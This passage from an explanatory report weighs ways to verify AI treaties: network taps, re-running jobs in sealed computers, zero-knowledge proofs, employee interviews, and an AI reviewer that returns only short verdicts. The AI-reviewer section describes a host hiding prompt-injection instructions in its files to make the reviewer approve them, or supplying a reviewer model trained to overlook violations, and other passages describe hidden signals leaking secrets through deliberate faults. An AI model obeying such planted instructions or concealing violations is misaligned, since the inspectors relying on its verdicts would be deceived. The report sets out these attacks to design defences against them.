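2. The inspecting party receives only the signed hashes. The host sees the same signal through a split optical fibre and recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
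3. The host keeps the data, along with a list of what each batch contains.
4. Later, the inspecting party picks some of the hashes at random. The host must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers at the site. If it has altered the data, the hashes will not match.
5. The sealed computers run the job again from the recorded inputs and check that they get the recorded output. They then test whether the job followed the rules, for example by using an approved model.
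6. A short result leaves the site once the computers agree on it.

The host has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspecting party will check. If 10,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the inspecting party can be 95% confident that no more than 0.03% of the records are false, however large the site is. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.03% is the work of about 30 chips. No human inspector could check 10,000 pieces of code with the same care.

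Cankaya also relies on a cheating host's need to stay hidden. An open attacker can keep trying after repeated failures, but a state that wants to keep the agreement's benefits while breaking it could lose them if a single failed attempt exposes it.

Like compute accounting, the design misses chips that the host never declared. Training is also harder to record than running finished models, because the chips exchange far more data. Results can differ slightly between machines, since the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. To address this, Cankaya proposes that the host record details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. He has used this method to reproduce results exactly for a model with four billion parameters.

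### Why re-running the work puts secrets at risk again

To repeat a job, the sealed computers must hold the host's model weights, its code and perhaps its customers' messages. The inspecting party will not rely on a computer that the host built, because the host could have designed it to approve everything. The host will suspect that the inspecting party designed its computer to steal this data.

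Cankaya would use at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting party and one by a third party. Each set does the same work, and nothing leaves unless their answers match. The host retransmits the result through its own equipment to strip out hidden signals, and the inspecting party compares what it sent with what came out. Baker and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which the inspecting party would supply and run the machines, while the host would guard the room around them, block radio signals and search the operators as they leave.

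Stopping every hidden signal is extremely difficult. For a whole data centre, Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more realistic. That is slow enough to protect the weights, but a short description of a training method could still leak in seconds. He therefore wants much stricter protection around the sealed computers, which might fill only three racks. Even then, a computer could send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer that blocks a result. Ten such faults could identify one method on a list prepared by a rival, so the parties would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

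A machine is easier to control than a person who has read the same files, because it makes no personal calls and never has to leave the site. The host has to control its messages while it works but can then erase or destroy it, so no hold period is necessary.

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for the sealed computers. The host could prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs to any of the inspecting party's machines. These proofs are slow to generate. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one AI chip. The inspecting party could still use the proofs to check a small random sample of the host's computations.

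The larger drawback is that the standard systems hide the model's weights but make its architecture public, and a new architecture may be one of the host's most valuable algorithmic secrets. Researchers have hidden the architecture for one simpler type of model, but Cankaya does not report anyone doing this for large language models.

### What engineers have built so far

Many of the parts exist. Stock exchanges and telephone companies use network taps, and the operator of the Frankfurt exchange has 60 devices to copy and record its traffic. Researchers have built a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, but it runs on a programmable switch that an attacker might reprogram. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version with its functions fixed in the hardware, which nobody has made.

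Engineers are also starting to combine these components. The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot system that taps a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and re-runs their work, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to servers in a research cluster so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

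A single rack is a very small trial for a system meant to monitor hundreds of thousands of chips owned by a hostile state. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around such devices until they have been substantially researched and tested. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology for Plan A would be ready in one to two years. Its author has recommended grants to organisations working on it, so he knows the field but may be hopeful about it. The estimate falls within Scher and Thiergart's earlier range of one to five years.

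### An AI reviewer that returns only a verdict

Re-running a job can prove that the host's records are true, but checking compliance with some rules also requires judgement. For example, someone has to decide whether an unusual piece of code is a forbidden training method, or whether a million political messages are advertising or a covert influence campaign. Cankaya suggests that an AI system inside the sealed computers could make these decisions.

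He cites a design called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries 2 bits, the same as a finding on the weekly form. The model could read every module instead of a sample of 150. The host could delete the model and its memory afterwards, which would solve the problem that led the parties to consider confinement.

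The limit on answers protects the host only if questions are also limited. With 12,000 answers, an inspecting party could extract 24,000 bits, enough for a full description of a method. It could do this even with an honest reviewer, by going through a list of techniques and asking whether the developer uses each one. The parties would have to agree on the questions in advance. A hundred questions a month would release at most 1,200 bits in six months, or about 25 words.

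Both sides also have to trust the AI reviewer. A host could hide instructions in its files to make the AI system approve them, an attack called prompt injection. The host might also supply a model it has trained to overlook certain violations, while a model from the inspecting party might report violations that did not happen. Nobody has a reliable way to find such hidden behaviour in a model.

The parties could choose the reviewer at random from several published models after the host has handed over its files. The host could not then tailor its instructions to the chosen model, although some tricks work on many models. The parties could also plant known violations among the files to see whether the reviewer finds them.

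The existing tests of AI reviewers are modest. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Claude had to judge, from readings such as chips' power use and temperature, whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one. Reading a hostile developer's code is much harder. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in rated their AI agents' judgement well below a human's. For now, an AI reviewer would be more useful for finding suspicious files than for clearing a host, and a person would still have to read what it found.

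### Asking people who already know the secrets

The host's employees can report a violation without any outsider reading the code. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and the inspecting party, with narrow questions agreed in advance. The host would let employees see some of its declarations so that they could report any false ones. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage them to speak.

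A large project has many possible witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Training a model in secret might also involve builders, electricians and maintenance staff. Governments could set up meetings with these witnesses quickly, since the meetings would require rooms and rules but no new machines.

A government could give the forbidden work to a small, carefully watched group and threaten their families to keep them quiet. The group could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The inspecting party therefore could not treat employees' silence as proof of compliance. But employees could reveal attempts to tamper with network taps or mislead inspectors, which would make taps and inspections harder to defeat.

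### The options compared

The start times in the table are rough judgements, except for the estimate of one to two years for re-running. Every option except employee reports also needs a separate search for chips and data centres that the host has not declared.

| Option | What leaks | What it can verify | How soon it could start | Who must trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confined inspectors | Little during the hold; afterwards, whatever inspectors remember and the rival still lacks | Rules about code and methods, usually from a sample | Months, once housing and rules are ready | The host trusts inspectors to stay silent after release; the inspecting party trusts their short verdicts |
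| Whole-lab inspection | Nearly all algorithmic secrets, and perhaps vulnerabilities and customer data | Nearly any rule at declared sites, including what a job is for | Weeks to months | The host trusts its rival not to exploit what inspectors learn about its security |
| Publishing the research | Algorithmic secrets, to everyone; weights and customer data stay protected | Nearly any rule about research, with the public's help | Months for publication; longer for guarded data centres | Each state trusts others not to use published methods on hidden chips |
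| Employee reports and interviews | Little, if the questions are narrow | Large violations that many people know about | Weeks to months | Employees trust the inspecting party to protect them; it trusts that some will speak |
| Network taps and re-running | Little if the seals hold; short secrets if they fail | Which model ran, what it produced, and rules that software can test | One to two years, perhaps longer | Each side trusts its own computers and the barriers around them |
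| Zero-knowledge proofs | The model's architecture, in standard systems | That the host ran a declared computation correctly | Unknown for the largest models | Both sides trust the proof software, but not each other's computers |
| AI reviewer | Up to 2 bits per answer, and more if the seals fail | Questions of judgement, less reliably than a person | After the sealed computers are ready | Both sides trust the reviewing model and the computers it runs on |
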